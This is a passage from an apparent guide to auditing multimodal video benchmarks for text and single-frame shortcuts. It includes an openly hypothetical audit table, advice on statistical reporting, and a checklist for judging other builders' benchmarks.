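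**Fixed or refreshed questions.** A fixed set lets readers compare models released years apart, but its questions gradually leak into training data. New questions avoid this but may be easier or harder, so the builder should keep some old ones in each edition to link the scores. Refreshing doesn't remove a shortcut if the new questions come from the same templates. Newer benchmarks don't necessarily have fewer shortcuts. In Song and colleagues' audit, 34% of benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 failed before models saw any part of the video, compared with 19% of older ones. There were only 26 older benchmarks, so the difference could be due to chance.

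**Testing people on the same inputs.** People's scores with the full video show whether the questions are answerable, and their scores without it show how well people can do using common sense alone. On Video-Index, a set of 840 hard questions that Song and colleagues selected from existing benchmarks, volunteers scored 55.0% with the video and 17.5% without it. GPT-6 Astra, which could use tools to inspect the video, scored 79.3%. The volunteers' 55.0% could mean that the questions are difficult or some are unclear, so builders should also ask people why they disagree with the answer key. As with VQA, a low human score without the video doesn't rule out shortcuts that a trained model could find.

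### An example of an audit report

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 four-option questions, with 400 for each of five abilities and a different video for every question. The table shows made-up results for two of the abilities. The same model produced the blind, one-frame, shuffled and full-video scores.

| Test | Relations | Order | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% | Random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. |
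| Frequency baseline | 26% | 27% | Repeating the most common answer for each question type adds at most 2 points. |
| Blind | 38% | 26% | The model can answer some relation questions from the text, but there is no sign of this for order. |
| Text-only probe | 49% | 29% | Training on the text raises accuracy on relations well above chance. For order, the result could be chance. |
| One frame | 66% | 31% | One frame is enough for most of the model's score on relations, but it helps only slightly with order. |
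| Shuffled frames | 70% | 33% | The model hardly needs the frame order for relations, but it does much worse on order without it. |
| Full video | 71% | 62% | The video adds 33 points to the blind score on relations and 36 on order. |

The grid predicted chance-level blind scores for both abilities, so the relation questions fail the blind test. The builder should find and fix the cues in the text of these questions before presenting 71% as a measure of spatial ability. The high one-frame and shuffled scores on relations are not a problem, because the grid predicted them.

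The order questions do much better, but the scores with one frame and with shuffled frames are both slightly too high to match the chance level predicted in the grid. The builder should look for questions in which a single frame reveals what happened first.

The report should also include how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose shuffling makes 136 right answers on order wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Accuracy then drops by 29 points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 34 for the drop. On relations, 22 answers are lost and 18 gained, so the drop is 1 point, with an interval of about −2 to 4. Reporting only the overall average of 66.5% for the two abilities would hide these changes and the difference between the two drops.

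Along with the table, the auditor should publish the model versions, prompts, number of frames, treatment of refusals, and number of separate videos or templates. Miller recommends printing the number of questions and groups beside each score. Song and colleagues publish a one-page card for each benchmark they audited, listing its chance level, ablation scores and share of near-duplicate questions.

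A report that counts questions that don't need the image should also include how many would look that way by chance. Degtiarev and colleagues found that three models had exactly the same average accuracy with and without the image on 20.2% of MMStar questions. After they randomly reassigned the no-image results to different questions, the figure was still 17.0%. The excess over chance was largest in math (6.6 points) and in science and technology (7.5 points). All three models got more than half of these questions wrong both with and without the image, so the questions weren't necessarily answerable from the text.

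### A checklist for judging someone else's benchmark

1. Do the builders name the abilities they test and say which ablations should lower the score?
2. Do they report the chance level and the frequency baseline for each kind of question?
3. Do they report blind scores for current models, with refusals counted separately? Scores far below chance are a warning sign. In Song and colleagues' audit, the reference model scored 25% with one frame on TimeBlind's two-option questions, perhaps because it often declined to answer.
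4. Has anyone trained a text-only probe, keeping questions about the same scene together?
5. If the questions are about relations or time, did the builders remove those specifically?
6. How many questions, and how many separate videos or templates, support each category score?
7. Did the builders keep only questions that a model got wrong? As shash42 explains, if a model gets 70% right and the builder keeps the other 30%, that model starts at 0%. An equally good model whose mistakes are unrelated would score 70% on what is left.
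8. Did people answer the questions both with and without the image or video?
9. Can outsiders inspect the questions and the models' answers?

Builders should repeat the whole audit, starting with the answer key, whenever they add, delete or rewrite questions. Changing the prompt, the scoring script or the frame sampling means rerunning every test that uses it. New models need their own blind tests, and the text-only probe should be rerun when a stronger language model becomes available to train. If a model's score rises sharply after someone releases training data in the benchmark's format, the auditor should test that model blind before treating the rise as progress in vision.
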